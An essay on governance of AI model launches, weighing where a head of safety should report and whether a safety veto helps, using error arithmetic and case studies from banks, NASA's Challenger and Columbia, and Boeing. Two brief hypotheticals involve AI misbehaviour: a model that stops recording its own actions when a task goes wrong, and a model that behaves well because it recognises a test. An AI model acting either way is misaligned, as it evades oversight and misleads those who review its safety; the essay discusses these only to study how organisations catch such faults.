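Suppose three weeks before a launch, a tester in the invented company finds that the new model sometimes stops recording its own actions when a long task goes wrong. The tester tells a team leader, who tells the head of safety, so the finding takes two steps to get there. The head of research can also hold up the launch, because the product department can't launch the finished model until the head of research hands it over.

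The table shows what happens to the warning under four arrangements. In the first, second and fourth, the head of safety can object but has no veto.

| Position of the head of safety | Who hears next | Steps from the tester to someone who can stop the launch | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under the head of research | Head of research | Three | Head of research, or the chief executive after a fourth step |
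| Under the chief executive | Chief executive | Three | Chief executive |
| In a matrix with research | Head of research hears at the same step as the head of safety | Two if both heads must sign, otherwise three | Either head if both must sign, otherwise the chief executive |
| Under the board | Directors | Three, plus any wait for a meeting | Board |

The number of steps a warning passes through hardly differs between reporting lines. The choice of line mostly determines who finally receives the warning and what that person could lose by acting on it.

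A head of research would understand the fault quickly and could put people to work on it the same day. But the head of research also promised the model for that date, and if they decide the fault is minor, the chief executive may never hear of it. Evidence from organisations that have used such a reporting line is needed to establish how far it changes reviewers' judgement.

If the head of safety reports to the chief executive, the research department cannot keep the warning to itself. But this gives the chief executive another surprise to handle, when ten a week were already too many. The researchers who could repair the model may also learn of the fault late unless the head of safety contacts them too.

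In the matrix, the tester works inside a research team and answers to both a safety manager and a research manager. Galbraith reserves the term for structures in which both sides report to the same leader at the same level, so sharing staff creates a matrix only if the heads of safety and research are equals. Both departments get the tester's information at once, but it can be unclear who makes the final decision. If the company requires both heads to sign off, either can stop the launch. Otherwise, the disagreement goes to the chief executive, or the more forceful head gets their way.

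The board could stop the launch even if the chief executive objected, but the launch might happen before the directors next met. The company could solve this by giving the head of safety a temporary veto over the launch, lasting until the directors meet.

A rough calculation shows why a second route for warnings can help. Suppose each person who hears of the fault passes it on nine times out of ten. If the head of safety reports to the head of research, four people must pass the warning on, so the chance that it reaches the chief executive is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. If the head of safety reports directly to the chief executive, only three people must pass it on, and the chance is 0.9³, or about 73%. In the matrix, the tester must first report the fault, and then two separate pairs of managers can each carry the warning. Each pair fails 19% of the time, so the chance is 0.9 × (1 − 0.19²), or about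 87%.

These figures are invented, and the last one assumes that the two pairs of managers fail independently. If the same deadline puts pressure on both departments, their managers may stay quiet about the same problems, which would reduce the advantage.

Giving the head of safety a veto would cut the path to two steps in all four arrangements. The reporting line would still matter, because it would determine who could overrule the head of safety and who set that person's pay.

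### When pay and schedules reward shipping

Suppose the company puts the head of safety directly under the chief executive, with a written veto, but changes nothing else. All staff bonuses, including the safety team's, still depend on launching by the end of the quarter. Managers still earn promotions by shipping products, and the schedule still allows only two days for a safety review after six months of training.

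The head of safety can now stop any launch, but the safety team would lose its bonuses as a result. Two days of tests would also produce little evidence to justify stopping a launch. The veto could therefore go unused for years even if nobody weakened the rule.

This is the main thing the Star Model adds to an organisation chart. Galbraith argued that rewards work only when they are consistent with the other design choices. He thought most redesigns spent far too much time on the chart and far too little on processes and rewards, partly because structural changes affect status and attract press coverage. Outsiders judging an AI company face a similar difficulty, since a published safety framework may describe committees and approvals but not how the company pays or promotes committee members.

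For its veto to work, a company would also need to make changes at the other points of the star. Galbraith Management Consultants' *Star Model Diagram* includes what a company does *not* do as part of strategy. If the strategy ruled out releasing a model without certain safeguards, a safety officer who blocked such a release would be carrying out the strategy. The schedule would need enough time for tests, and the safety staff's bonuses could not depend on the launch date. The company would also need to hire people who can cope with conflict with colleagues, a skill that Galbraith considers necessary in any matrix.

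Paying safety staff for each launch they stop would also be a mistake, since it would encourage needless objections. Paying them for being right is better in principle but hard to do, because a model that never launches gives little evidence of the harm it would have caused.

Galbraith also explains how to limit the drawbacks of a central unit, using the example of companies that had gathered their scattered internet projects into one department. These departments reduced duplication, but they were further from the work and had become internal monopolies with little reason to respond to colleagues. He suggests that such a unit plan its work with other departments and agree on a level of service. The unit's pay should depend partly on meeting that level, and some of its staff should be managers on loan for a year or two.

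Only part of this advice suits a safety department with a veto. Joint planning and an agreed time for each review would help everyone. But rewarding the department for fast service could weaken the veto, because the quickest way to finish a review is to approve the model. Staff on loan from research would know the work well, but they might soon return to the managers whose launch they had stopped. The company could use them to find and explain problems, and give the veto to someone who won't be going back to those managers.

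### How far the theory can guide an AI company

The Star Model is a practitioner's framework. Galbraith learned much of what he knew from consulting for large companies, reading the business press and talking to executives. These are good ways to find problems a theorist might miss, but weak tests of whether a solution works, because a consultant seldom sees what would have happened without it.

Galbraith also rejects any single best design and tells managers to choose the one that fits their strategy, which he calls the company's "formula for winning". If an AI company's strategy is to release every model before its competitors, the best-fitting structure may include only a weak safety veto. The framework can help a company that already wants an effective veto, but it doesn't give other companies a reason to adopt one.

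A safety veto also fits awkwardly into a company doing frontier research. Mintzberg's *Structure in 5's* associates complex, fast-changing environments with "adhocracy", in which small groups of specialists coordinate by adjusting to one another and follow few formal rules. Much of an AI laboratory's work seems to match this description. A veto with fixed triggers has more in common with "machine bureaucracy", which relies on standard procedures and tends to occur in simple, stable environments. Mintzberg accepts that contradictory pressures will push some organisations into hybrid forms. A company that needs both open-ended research and a dependable way to stop it could plausibly become such a hybrid, though friction between the two is likely.

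The information-processing view is incomplete because it treats the difficulty mainly as a shortage of information or of time to absorb it. Daft and Lengel (1986) add equivocality, which means that people can read the same situation in conflicting ways. When a model behaves well in a test, one researcher may conclude that it is safe and another that it recognised the test. More results of the same kind will not settle the disagreement, so the two need to discuss what would change their minds. A veto holder who sees only a dashboard may not know that they disagree. More capacity to process information also does not help when a manager understands a warning but prefers not to pass it on. The Star Model is more useful here than the earlier theory because it includes rewards.

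Statistical research offers modest support for the idea that organisational form matters. *Organizational configurations and performance* (1997) combined 40 tests and found that a company's configuration, the way its features fit together, explained part of its performance, though much depended on other causes. The research concerned business strategy, not accident prevention. *Dimensional research on organization structure*, a later meta-analysis, notes that apart from one reading of Max Weber's account of bureaucracy, no widely accepted theory explains why researchers group the usual structural dimensions together or how they should relate to each other. Galbraith's four dimensions overlap with that list, so they are safer to use as questions about a proposed veto than as a formula for where to put it.

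## How does a veto change the mistakes an organisation makes?

A reviewer who hears every warning in time can still approve an unsafe model or block a safe one. Adding a veto normally means that a company releases fewer unsafe models but blocks more safe ones.

### One approval or two

In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, the economists Sah and Stiglitz (1986) assumed that people who judge projects sometimes reject good ones and accept bad ones. They compared how these individual errors combine in two extreme forms of organisation. In a "hierarchy", a project goes ahead only if every reviewer approves it. In a "polyarchy", any one reviewer can approve it alone. A hierarchy lets through fewer bad projects than a polyarchy but rejects more good ones.

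A hierarchy in this sense gives every reviewer a veto. A polyarchy is more like a company where a team refused by one safety reviewer can try another.

Suppose each reviewer at an AI company approves 95% of safe models and 20% of unsafe ones, and that reviewers make their mistakes independently. If two reviewers must both approve a model, so each has a veto, 0.2² = 4% of unsafe models get through and the company blocks 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% of safe ones. If either reviewer can approve a model alone, the company blocks it only when both reject it. Then 1 − 0.8² = 36% of unsafe models get through and the company blocks 0.05² = 0.25% of safe ones.

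The table adds two arrangements with a third reviewer. All the rates follow from the same invented figures.

| Who must approve | Unsafe models released | Safe models blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 20% | 5% |
| Either of two | 36% | 0.25% |
| Both of two | 4% | 9.75% |
| Any two of three | 10.4% | 0.7% |
| All three | 0.8% | 14.3% |

### When a second veto is worth its cost

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 models, 100 are unsafe. A single reviewer would release 20 of the unsafe models and block 45 of the safe ones. A second veto would block 16 more unsafe models and about 43 more safe ones. The second veto is therefore worthwhile if releasing an unsafe model is more than about 2.7 times as harmful as blocking a safe one.

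In general, let π be the share of models that are unsafe, *s* the chance that a reviewer approves a safe model and *u* the chance that they approve an unsafe one. The second veto pays when the ratio of the two costs is greater than

(1 − π) × *s*(1 − *s*) ÷ [π × *u*(1 − *u*)].

Whether a second veto is worthwhile depends heavily on π, the share of models that are unsafe. If only 1% are unsafe, an unsafe release has to be more than about 29 times as bad as a needless block to justify the veto. If half are unsafe, the veto is worthwhile even when an unsafe release is only a third as bad as a needless block. A company can therefore benefit more from a second veto by reserving it for models that already show signs of danger, as long as it can recognise those signs.

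People can accept this arithmetic and still disagree about a particular model. Suppose blocking a safe model costs $100 million in delay and lost sales. An unsafe release would then have to cost more than about $270 million on average to justify the second veto. A model with an even chance of causing $1 billion of damage has an average cost of $500 million, so the second veto is justified. If the chance is only 10%, the average cost falls to $100 million and the second veto costs more than it saves.

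An unsafe release is probably more harmful, relative to a needless block, than a company's own accounts suggest. A needless block often ends after more tests, so the company loses time rather than the whole value of the model. Much of the damage from an unsafe release would also fall on people outside the company. A chief executive who counts only fines and lost customers may therefore sincerely conclude that a veto is too expensive when the public would disagree.

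Each additional veto brings a smaller gain. With the original figures, a third veto is worthwhile only if an unsafe release does about 12.7 times as much harm as a needless block. Sah (1991) discusses Moore and Shannon's engineering theorem that a designer can build a perfectly reliable system from unreliable parts. Perfect reliability requires an infinite number of parts, which to an economist means an infinite cost.

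A committee can avoid part of the trade-off. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) examines how large a committee should be and how much agreement it should require, given that each evaluation costs something. In the example above, requiring approval from any two of three reviewers leads to fewer mistakes of both kinds than relying on a single reviewer. Majority voting works well when each reviewer has a similar chance of spotting the problem. But nobody on that committee has a veto, so if only the biologist can see why a model is dangerous, the other two can outvote her.

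### When reviewers miss the same things

All of these figures are based on the assumption that reviewers make mistakes independently. But reviewers at a real company may read the same test report, trust the same colleagues and worry about the same launch date. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test could mislead all of them.

Suppose the second reviewer approves 80% of the unsafe models that the first one approved. Then 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% of unsafe models get through, compared with 20% under one reviewer and 4% under two independent ones. The second veto therefore prevents only a quarter as many unsafe releases as it would if the reviewers were independent. If the second reviewer still blocks safe models as often as before, the second veto is worthwhile only when an unsafe release does at least about 10.7 times as much harm as a needless block.

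Reviewers may also become less careful because they know somebody else will check. If each of two independent reviewers relaxed enough to approve 45% of unsafe models, about 20% would pass both, which is no better than one careful reviewer working alone.

In *Understanding the Challenger Disaster*, the political scientist Heimann (1993) applied this kind of reasoning to NASA's behaviour before and after the accident. He extended Martin Landau's work on redundancy, the idea that backup people or offices can make an organisation more reliable, into a theory that covers both types of error. Adding an office that must approve a launch makes an unsafe launch less likely, while adding one that can approve a launch by itself makes needless delay less likely but launches somewhat less safe.

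Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* describes a telephone conference about the weather among 34 people in three places on the evening before the space shuttle Challenger's launch in January 1986. The forecast for the night was 22°F (−5.5°C). Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, feared that the cold would stiffen the boosters' rubber seals, and the company at first advised against launching. NASA managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers withdrew it before the call ended. Challenger exploded 73 seconds after launch the next day, killing all seven people aboard.

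Thiokol's approval of the Challenger launch was worth much less as a separate check once its managers had changed their answer in response to objections from NASA, their customer. The decision was therefore less well protected than the number of people whose agreement NASA sought would suggest. NASA's own safety staff could add little. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, the chief engineer had overall responsibility for safety, reliability and quality assurance, with a staff of 20. Only one of them spent as much as a quarter of his time on the shuttle's maintainability, reliability and quality assurance.

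More inspectors could have saved the crew only if they had questioned the design of the seals as well as checking that parts matched it. Days after the accident, the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported an inspector's claim that NASA had only about 90 quality control inspectors left and planned to cut the number further, but noted that there was no evidence that the cuts had caused the explosion.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan (1997) traces the decision to launch Challenger to conditions that existed inside NASA long before the launch, and to early warning signs that people ignored or misread. She rejects the common story that managers knowingly broke safety rules. If she is right, a veto holder who had risen through NASA might also have learned to see damaged seals as normal and approved the launch in good faith. NASA came to treat falling foam in much the same way before it lost the shuttle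 Columbia in 2003.

One accident cannot show how much a different structure would have helped, since NASA changed many things at once afterwards. Heimann's later book adds evidence by comparing NASA's crewed flights with how the FDA, the American medicines regulator, handles new drugs. The FDA risks the same two kinds of error, approving a harmful drug or keeping a useful one from patients.

### What happened when a bank required a second approval

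The effect of a second approval is much easier to measure in banks, because they make thousands of similar decisions and find out within a few years which ones went wrong. Berg (2015), in *Playing the Devil's Advocate*, measured this effect using about 75,000 mortgage applications to a major European bank between 2008 and 2011.

A loan officer at the bank entered each applicant's details into a computer system, which produced a credit rating (higher for riskier applicants) and compared the size of the loan with the value of the home. Loan officers could approve safer applications themselves, but a risk manager made the final decision on riskier ones, usually within a day or two. The bank paid loan officers according to how much they lent, while risk managers received a fixed salary and took the blame if too many loans failed.

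Until May 2009, risk managers had to approve only loans worth more than the home itself. The bank then extended the requirement to some smaller loans to people with poor ratings. This let Berg compare the change in defaults among the newly covered loans with the change among other loans over the same period. He also compared loans just on either side of the new cutoff, where the borrowers were very similar.

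The odds that a borrower would default within two years fell by almost 60% in the before-and-after comparison and by 66% at the line. The effect also appears in the raw default rates for loans worth 90% to 100% of the home. Before the change, when neither group needed a second approval, the rates were 9.36% for borrowers with a rating of 5 and 14.15% for those with a rating of 6, which meant higher risk in the bank's own system, according to Berg's conference slides. After the change, borrowers with a rating of 6 needed a second approval and 2.54% of them defaulted, compared with 4.36% of borrowers with a rating of 5, who did not need one.

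Some of the drop at the line may have come from loan officers changing the details they entered to avoid a review. When Berg used the details they had entered first, the estimated reduction in the default rate was 2.9 percentage points instead of 3.3, with weaker statistical support. An AI company should expect the same temptation if a test score just below a threshold lets a team avoid the veto.

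The bank lost business by requiring a second approval. About 43% of the applications that did not need one ended in a loan, compared with 28% of those that did, though the two groups of applicants already differed. Risk managers accepted roughly 80% of the applications they saw. By Berg's rough estimate, about 15% of the people they rejected would have defaulted within two years. The other 85% or so would have kept up their payments for that long, so most of the refusals were mistakes in the sense used above. Berg still thinks the bank gained, because it earned a margin of only about 1% a year on a loan and stood to lose far more when one failed.

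In *Session on "Risk Management"*, a discussion of Berg's results at a Chicago conference, DeYoung (2014) accepted that the effect was large and robust but questioned whether the policy would always be worthwhile. The bank introduced it in a downturn, when defaults were high, and in better times the same rule might turn away too many good customers. DeYoung also asked how the policy affected the bank's earnings, growth and loan officer turnover, which Berg had not measured. His first objection fits the formula above, since a second veto becomes more valuable when the share of bad loans rises, as it does in a downturn.

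Berg attributes the improvement to the risk managers' different incentives. If their greater experience were the reason, they should have made the most difference to inexperienced loan officers, and they did not. Nor did they make more difference with existing customers, whom loan officers might have wanted to please. Berg compares the risk manager to the devil's advocate, the official who argued against a candidate for sainthood in the Catholic Church. He told the conference that the Church rarely rejected anyone at that stage because the official's presence was enough to keep the proposals sound.

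The calculation assumed that a fixed share of models is unsafe, but a veto may lower that share by discouraging people from submitting bad proposals. A research team that expects a hard review may repair a model before asking for approval. A veto that nobody has used for a year could be deterring bad proposals, or it could be a formality.

The bank result is the best evidence here that a second approval can reduce bad decisions, but an AI company could not expect the same percentage reduction. The bank's risk managers saw thousands of applications and could learn from past defaults. An AI company makes only a handful of major launches a year, and if one causes no visible harm in its first months, that may be luck.

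### Why an uninformed veto becomes a rubber stamp

A person can hold a veto and still have almost no influence. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, explain this by distinguishing formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Real authority depends on who has the information. Shareholders, for example, have the formal right to choose a company's directors, but often know too little to do more than accept management's nominees.

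This can happen to a veto in the earlier example. Of the 1,000 models, the first reviewer approves 875, of which 20 are unsafe. Suppose these 875 go to a veto holder who cannot understand the tests and so cannot tell safe models from unsafe ones. Blocking all of them would stop about 43 safe models for every unsafe one. Unless an unsafe release is more than 43 times as harmful as a needless block, this veto holder would do best to approve everything. An informed veto would be worth having at any ratio above 2.7, so between 2.7 and 43 the company loses a useful safeguard because the veto holder has good reason never to use it.

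Aghion and Tirole list several conditions that give subordinates more real authority, including an overloaded superior, an urgent decision and lenient rules. These could easily coincide in the week before a major launch. A chief executive with too many surprises to study, as in Galbraith's account, will rely on whoever wrote the summary, and if that was the research department, it has in effect made the decision.

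The veto holder doesn't need to know more than everyone else. The risk managers in Berg's study worked from the same documents as the loan officers and never spoke to the borrowers. In one case, a risk manager turned down a loan for an old house because the application left out the cost of refurbishing it. The loan officer could have noticed the omission but was paid for lending. The risk manager needed the complete file and enough time to read it. Similarly, a safety reviewer would need the test results as well as the research team's conclusions.

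A formal veto can also help its holder get information. Researchers have more reason to answer questions from someone who can stop their launch than from an adviser they can ignore. But Aghion and Tirole find that subordinates show more initiative when they have more real authority, and less when a superior takes back control. Researchers who expect frequent refusals might stop proposing ambitious work or become more careful about what they write down.

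By the same reasoning, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may have more influence than its lack of a veto implies. If the chief executive cannot judge a test of a model's ability to attack computer networks, they may follow the group's recommendation. The group has the least influence when the chief executive feels well informed and disagrees with it, because the chief executive has the formal right to decide.

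### Would a veto change who gets the job?

One participant in an online discussion suggested that OpenAI give a veto over the development and deployment of models to the chair of the Safety Advisory Group and the head of the Preparedness team, which assessed the most serious risks. The argument is that both are close to the evidence, and without a veto they can only hope that leadership listens to them.

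A reply called the idea possibly quite good but less obvious than it looked, because a post's power affects who is chosen for it. A company might choose someone with deep understanding, independence and caution for a purely advisory post, but someone more accommodating for a post that could stop a launch. The reply therefore considered it a mistake to compare the same person with and without a veto, and concluded that an adviser who finds problems and has to persuade people is better than a veto holder who finds none.

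An example with invented numbers shows when this would be true. Suppose a sharp adviser without a veto spots 90% of unsafe models, and leadership acts on 80% of the warnings. The adviser then stops 72% of unsafe models. A more accommodating reviewer with a veto spots 60% and stops all of those. The adviser does better as long as leadership acts on more than two thirds of the warnings. But leadership is least likely to listen when a model is valuable and a competitor is close behind. If it then acts on only 40% of the warnings, the adviser stops 36% of unsafe models, far fewer than the reviewer with the veto.

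The reply offers no evidence that companies choose people in this way, and a veto could also attract stronger candidates. A strong candidate may turn down a job that carries responsibility for safety without any power over it. A chief executive who dislikes objections can appoint someone compliant even when the role is only advisory, though a veto gives them a stronger motive to do so.

The objection is strongest at a company like OpenAI, where the published rules let the chief executive or a delegate choose the group's members and chair. In a related model from Sah and Stiglitz (1986), *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems*, the quality of managers varies more over time when the power to appoint them is more centralised, because a very capable person at the top makes much better choices and a poor one does more damage. The model concerns managers in general,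 but it suggests that a veto holder picked by one chief executive would be only as dependable as that chief executive's judgement.

This is an argument for changing how the company fills the post when it adds the veto. If the board appointed the veto holder, the chief executive would have less chance to pick someone accommodating. The company could also keep its sharpest critic as an adviser and give the veto to someone else, who would have to hear the critic before approving a launch. The adviser would not have to win over the chief executive, and the veto holder would have a source of information outside the research department.

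## Should safety reviewers report to the managers whose work they check?

A board may choose a veto holder once every few years, but in most companies that person's manager has the most say each year over their pay, budget and chances of promotion. A safety reviewer who reports to the head of research therefore depends on the person whose launch they may have to stop.

Whoever manages a company's safety reviewers doesn't also have to make the final decision about a model. For example, the chief executive could decide on every launch while a committee of the board sets the head of safety's pay. Some good arguments for leaving the final decision with the chief executive therefore don't support letting the research department manage the people who review its work.

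### The case for a separate reporting line

People who favour separation point out that a safety objection is certain to delay a manager's project this quarter, while the accident it might prevent is uncertain and may happen years later to somebody else. The manager can discourage objections without threatening anyone, because reviewers will notice if the last few promotions went to colleagues who rarely objected.

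Reviewers may also sincerely come to share the developers' view of risk. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) reports Arndorfer and Minto's criticism that bank staff who checked risk-takers were too close to them and could pick up their appetite for risk. A safety tester who has spent a year with a model's developers may similarly come to see its faults as ordinary.

Moving a reviewer's pay out of the project's control makes the reviewer only partly independent. A reviewer with a secure salary can still do little if the head of research controls the computing time for tests. And if nearly all the senior technical jobs are in research, a young tester will still care what the head of research thinks. Full separation requires a budget and a career path that the project doesn't control. This arrangement costs more, and reviewers in a separate department may hear less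 about the work.

### The case for the chief executive as final decision-maker

People who would leave the decision with the chief executive argue that this makes accountability clear. The board knows whom to dismiss if a release goes badly or if the company holds back a valuable model for no good reason. A safety officer with a veto takes the blame for accidents but rarely for lost sales or delayed research, and so has reason to block too much.

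In a related argument, Schuett gives ultimate responsibility for managing AI risk to an executive below the chief executive, the one in charge of research or product development. He advises against splitting this responsibility between several people because that can dilute it. He also quotes Davies and Zhivitskaya on a common complaint about layered risk management: "when there are several people in charge—no one really is".

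Line managers also know more than reviewers about many of the choices. The people who built a model know which feature they could remove to make it safer, and what removing it would break. The chief executive knows about contracts, competitors and the state of the company's other models. Delaying a release sometimes makes customers less safe, for example when they have to keep using an older model with a known flaw. A reviewer who looks at one model at a time may overlook this.

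Requiring a second department to agree to every change can also delay an urgent repair during an attack. OpenAI avoids this delay by not letting its advisory group stall decisions.

These are good reasons to have one person decide, but weaker reasons to let that person or the project manage the reviewers. If an objection never reaches the chief executive, the board will find it hard to blame them for ignoring it. If it comes in writing from someone the research department can't silence, the chief executive is more accountable for the decision. The need for speed applies mostly to repairs and emergency stops, and a company can exempt those from review without exempting launches.

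Accountability is also less effective when the harm is very large. Dismissing a chief executive may be a fair response to a failed product, but it doesn't compensate the victims of a serious accident, and the threat of dismissal may not deter someone who expects a huge reward if the launch goes well.

Safety reviewers should probably sit outside the project they review, even if the chief executive keeps the final decision. It is harder to say whether the head of safety should report to the chief executive or to the board, and banks have tried both arrangements.

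### Banks whose risk officers reported to the board

A bank's chief risk officer oversees the risks that its lenders and traders take. Before the financial crisis of 2007–2008, most banks had only a head of risk, who usually reported to the finance chief and had no influence on strategy, according to *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012). The paper compares how banks organised risk management in 2006 with their share returns from July 2007 to December 2008.

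Aebi and colleagues compared reporting lines at 85 fairly large American banks, whose shares lost 26% on average over 18 months of the financial crisis. They adjusted for size, capital, lending and other differences. Compared with banks that had neither reporting line, share returns were 24 to 33 percentage points higher where the risk officer reported to the board and 28 to 37 points lower where the officer reported to the chief executive. Return on equity over the two crisis years was also about 7 to 10 points higher with a line to the board and 12 to 17 points lower with a line to the chief executive.

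These are very large differences, but they come from very few banks. Only seven of the 85 had a risk officer who reported to the board, and only six had one who reported to the chief executive. The published statistics for the basic comparison imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7 to 41 points for the advantage of reporting to the board. For the disadvantage of reporting to the chief executive, the interval runs from almost nothing to 55 points. Aebi and colleagues got similar results with other measures of performance, but those results relied on the same few banks.

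Some of their other findings give little support to the idea that adding posts and committees makes a company safer. Having the risk officer among a bank's top executives made no detectable difference to its returns. Banks with a separate risk committee did worse unless the committee met often. On the basic estimates, a committee had to meet more than six times a year to offset the apparent disadvantage of having one, but committees met only about four times a year on average.

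Boards were not reliably cautious either. Banks with more independent directors did no better in the crisis, and in some comparisons did significantly worse. Aebi and colleagues suggest that boards had pushed their banks to make more money for shareholders by taking risks that looked worthwhile until the crisis. A head of safety who reports to such a board avoids pressure from the chief executive but may face the same pressure from the directors.

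The study also measures outcomes for shareholders, whereas the main worry about an AI model is often harm to people outside the company. Aebi and colleagues warn that their preferred arrangement, in which the risk officer and the chief executive both report to the board, may reduce a bank's performance in ordinary years. An AI company that adopted it would have to accept that possible reduction without knowing when, or whether, a bad year would come.

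### Do careful banks simply choose stronger risk officers?

A cautious bank might take fewer risks and also give its risk officer more power. It would then do well in a crisis even if the officer achieved nothing.

Suppose there are 50 cautious banks, of which 10% fail in a crisis, and 50 aggressive banks, of which 40% fail. Strong risk officers don't affect either rate, but 40 of the cautious banks have one, compared with 10 of the aggressive banks. Among the 50 banks with strong risk officers, 8 fail, or 16%. Among the other 50, 17 fail, or 34%. A researcher who couldn't observe how cautious each bank was would conclude that strong risk officers roughly halve the number of failures.

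Aebi and colleagues measured governance before the crisis, so the crisis can't have caused the reporting lines they recorded. But they acknowledge that they had no valid instrument, meaning something that changed a bank's reporting line without otherwise affecting its performance. They could not rule out that something else, such as a bank's caution, explained both.

In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) scored the strength of risk management at 72 American bank holding companies for every year from 1994 to 2009. These companies held 78% of the banking system's assets in 2007. The score covers whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether that person was an executive and among the five best paid, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. It also includes the experience of the board's risk committee and how often it met. It doesn't include whom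 the risk officer reported to, so the study is about risk officers' standing rather than their reporting line.

Their main outcome was tail risk, the average loss on a bank's shares over the worst 5% of trading days in a year. A bank whose score before the crisis was one standard deviation higher had about 11% lower tail risk during it. Its return on assets was 89% higher relative to the average, and its annual share return was about 42% higher. Ellul and Yerramilli advise great caution about the size of these differences, because they come from a simple comparison between banks in exceptional years. Banks with stronger risk management also seemed to hold fewer of the riskier mortgage securities, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the analysis allowed for a more flexible effect of bank size.

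Banks' behaviour after the Russian financial crisis of 1998 helps to test whether caution explained the pattern. If banks adjust their controls to their risks, those that suffered most should have strengthened risk management most. Instead, the banks with the worst losses had weaker risk management in later years and improved it no more than others did. This fits the idea that each bank has a fairly fixed attitude to risk, which shapes both its business and its controls. It also gives reason to doubt that a company will repair its safety structure after a scare.

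Ellul and Yerramilli then compared each bank with itself in other years, which removes the effect of any permanent difference in caution between banks. Banks still tended to have lower tail risk after years in which their risk management was stronger. However, a bank that became more cautious in a particular year could have strengthened its risk management and reduced its tail risk at the same time, and they found it very difficult to separate this from a real effect of the controls. Further statistical tests suggested that changes in caution could not fully explain the result.

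A later study reached a much less favourable conclusion about risk officers. *The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017), by Dobbin, Kim Pernell and Jiwook Jung, starts from the fact that many banks appointed chief risk officers around 2000 and then greatly increased their holdings of new, untested derivatives. The sample was the 157 largest American banks, according to *3 Reasons Chief Risk Officers Fail* (2017), a blog post by the risk management company Ncontracts. According to the University of Toronto, where Pernell works, she says the appointments increased the kind of risky behaviour that helped lead to the 2008 crash.

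Dobbin and his co-authors offer two explanations. The first is that risk officers aimed to get the best return for a given amount of risk, and derivatives suited that aim. According to a press release from the American Sociological Association, they came to see a bank's safety margin as a waste of shareholders' money and used derivatives to raise risk to the permitted limit. The second is that appointing a risk officer may have made other managers feel that the bank had dealt with risk, so they became less careful.

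The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because a bank could have a chief risk officer without giving the post much influence. All the banks that Ellul and Yerramilli followed had a chief risk officer by 2008, but in 2009 fewer than half of those officers were among their bank's five best-paid executives. Ellul and Yerramilli also found that banks with larger derivatives businesses tended to have stronger risk management, which could mean that risk officers encouraged derivatives or that banks with many derivatives hired risk officers.

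Dobbin's study gives AI companies reason to worry about the safety reviewer's job as well as the reporting line. A head of safety who reports to the board could still make the company less safe if their task is to get each model released as close as possible to the limit of acceptable danger. Neither bank study measured veto power, so even convincing evidence that rank or reporting line matters would not show how much a veto adds.

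### What NASA changed after Columbia

At NASA, the managers who wanted to fly could also waive a technical requirement for a particular flight. The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. Foam from the fuel tank had struck the left wing during launch. Engineers wanted pictures of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but the mission's managers did not pursue the request.

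The board that investigated the Columbia accident reported in August 2003 that the shuttle's safety staff depended for resources on the programme they were supposed to check. It called for an independent technical authority, an engineering office separate from project management that would set technical requirements and have sole power to waive them. NASA headquarters would fund the office, which would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. The board also wanted the headquarters safety office to have direct authority over the shuttle's safety staff.

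A technical authority has a narrow kind of veto. It can't decide that a mission isn't worth flying, but if it refuses to waive a requirement, the programme has to meet that requirement or appeal. An AI company could give a similar office control over its security and testing requirements. The head of research would still choose which models to build and when to propose a launch, but could no longer shorten a required test to meet the launch date.

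NASA first gave the authority to its chief engineer, who delegated it to senior engineers responsible for particular technical fields. From 2006, the authority instead ran through the engineering departments of NASA's field centres, with parallel authorities for safety and crew health. Programme managers remained responsible for their missions, while the people who checked the technical work were funded from outside the programme. The 2006 change put the authority closer to the engineers doing the work, but may have slightly weakened its independence, since a centre's director has an interest in keeping the programme's work there.

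NASA's revised rules gave dissenters a way to appeal. Someone who disagrees with a decision can accept it or register a formal dissent, which goes up the programme's chain of command and the technical one at the same time. If the two managers at one level can't agree, the dissent goes to the two at the next level, and the NASA administrator makes the final decision if necessary. The programme manager may go ahead in the meantime, but must tell the level above. If a safety risk remains after all precautions, the technical authority must also formally agree to it, and the people whose lives are at risk must consent. An AI company would find the consent requirement hard to copy, because the people at risk from a model may be the general public.

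In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both declined to support the launch of the shuttle Discovery, because foam could still break off from part of the tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, decided to launch. The two officials did not take the matter further, since a crew with a damaged shuttle could have waited for rescue at the space station. Discovery flew in July and came back safely.

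The safe return doesn't prove that Griffin was right, because even a launch with a substantial chance of disaster will usually succeed. But the objection reached Griffin, who had the final say, and he overruled it openly and took responsibility. In Columbia's case, the engineers' concern had stopped several levels lower. NASA had kept one accountable decision-maker while making it much harder for a programme to keep bad news from reaching him.

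### Why Boeing's reviewers still felt pressure

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, lets certain employees of aircraft manufacturers, including some at Boeing, certify on its behalf that a design meets the rules. These employees can refuse to approve a design, a power that most AI safety staff lack, but the manufacturer still pays them.

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Congressional investigators later published results from an internal 2016 survey of Boeing employees who did certification work on the US regulator's behalf. Of those who answered, 39% perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey recorded perceptions, so it can't show that pressure changed any particular approval. Still, people who are afraid to report pressure are also likely to hesitate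 before refusing approval.

In September 2019, Boeing announced that its engineers would report to its chief engineer, who reports to the chief executive. Until then, they had reported mainly to the managers of their business units and aircraft programmes. Boeing also set up a central safety organisation. A roughly equivalent arrangement at an AI company would have safety testers report to a head of safety instead of the head of research.

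An expert panel convened by the FAA examined the results in February 2024. It found that Boeing's new way of managing the certifying employees had reduced but not eliminated the opportunities for interference and retaliation. Managers could still retaliate through salaries and the rankings that determined who would be furloughed first. The panel also found a gap between how senior managers described the company's safety culture and how other employees experienced it.

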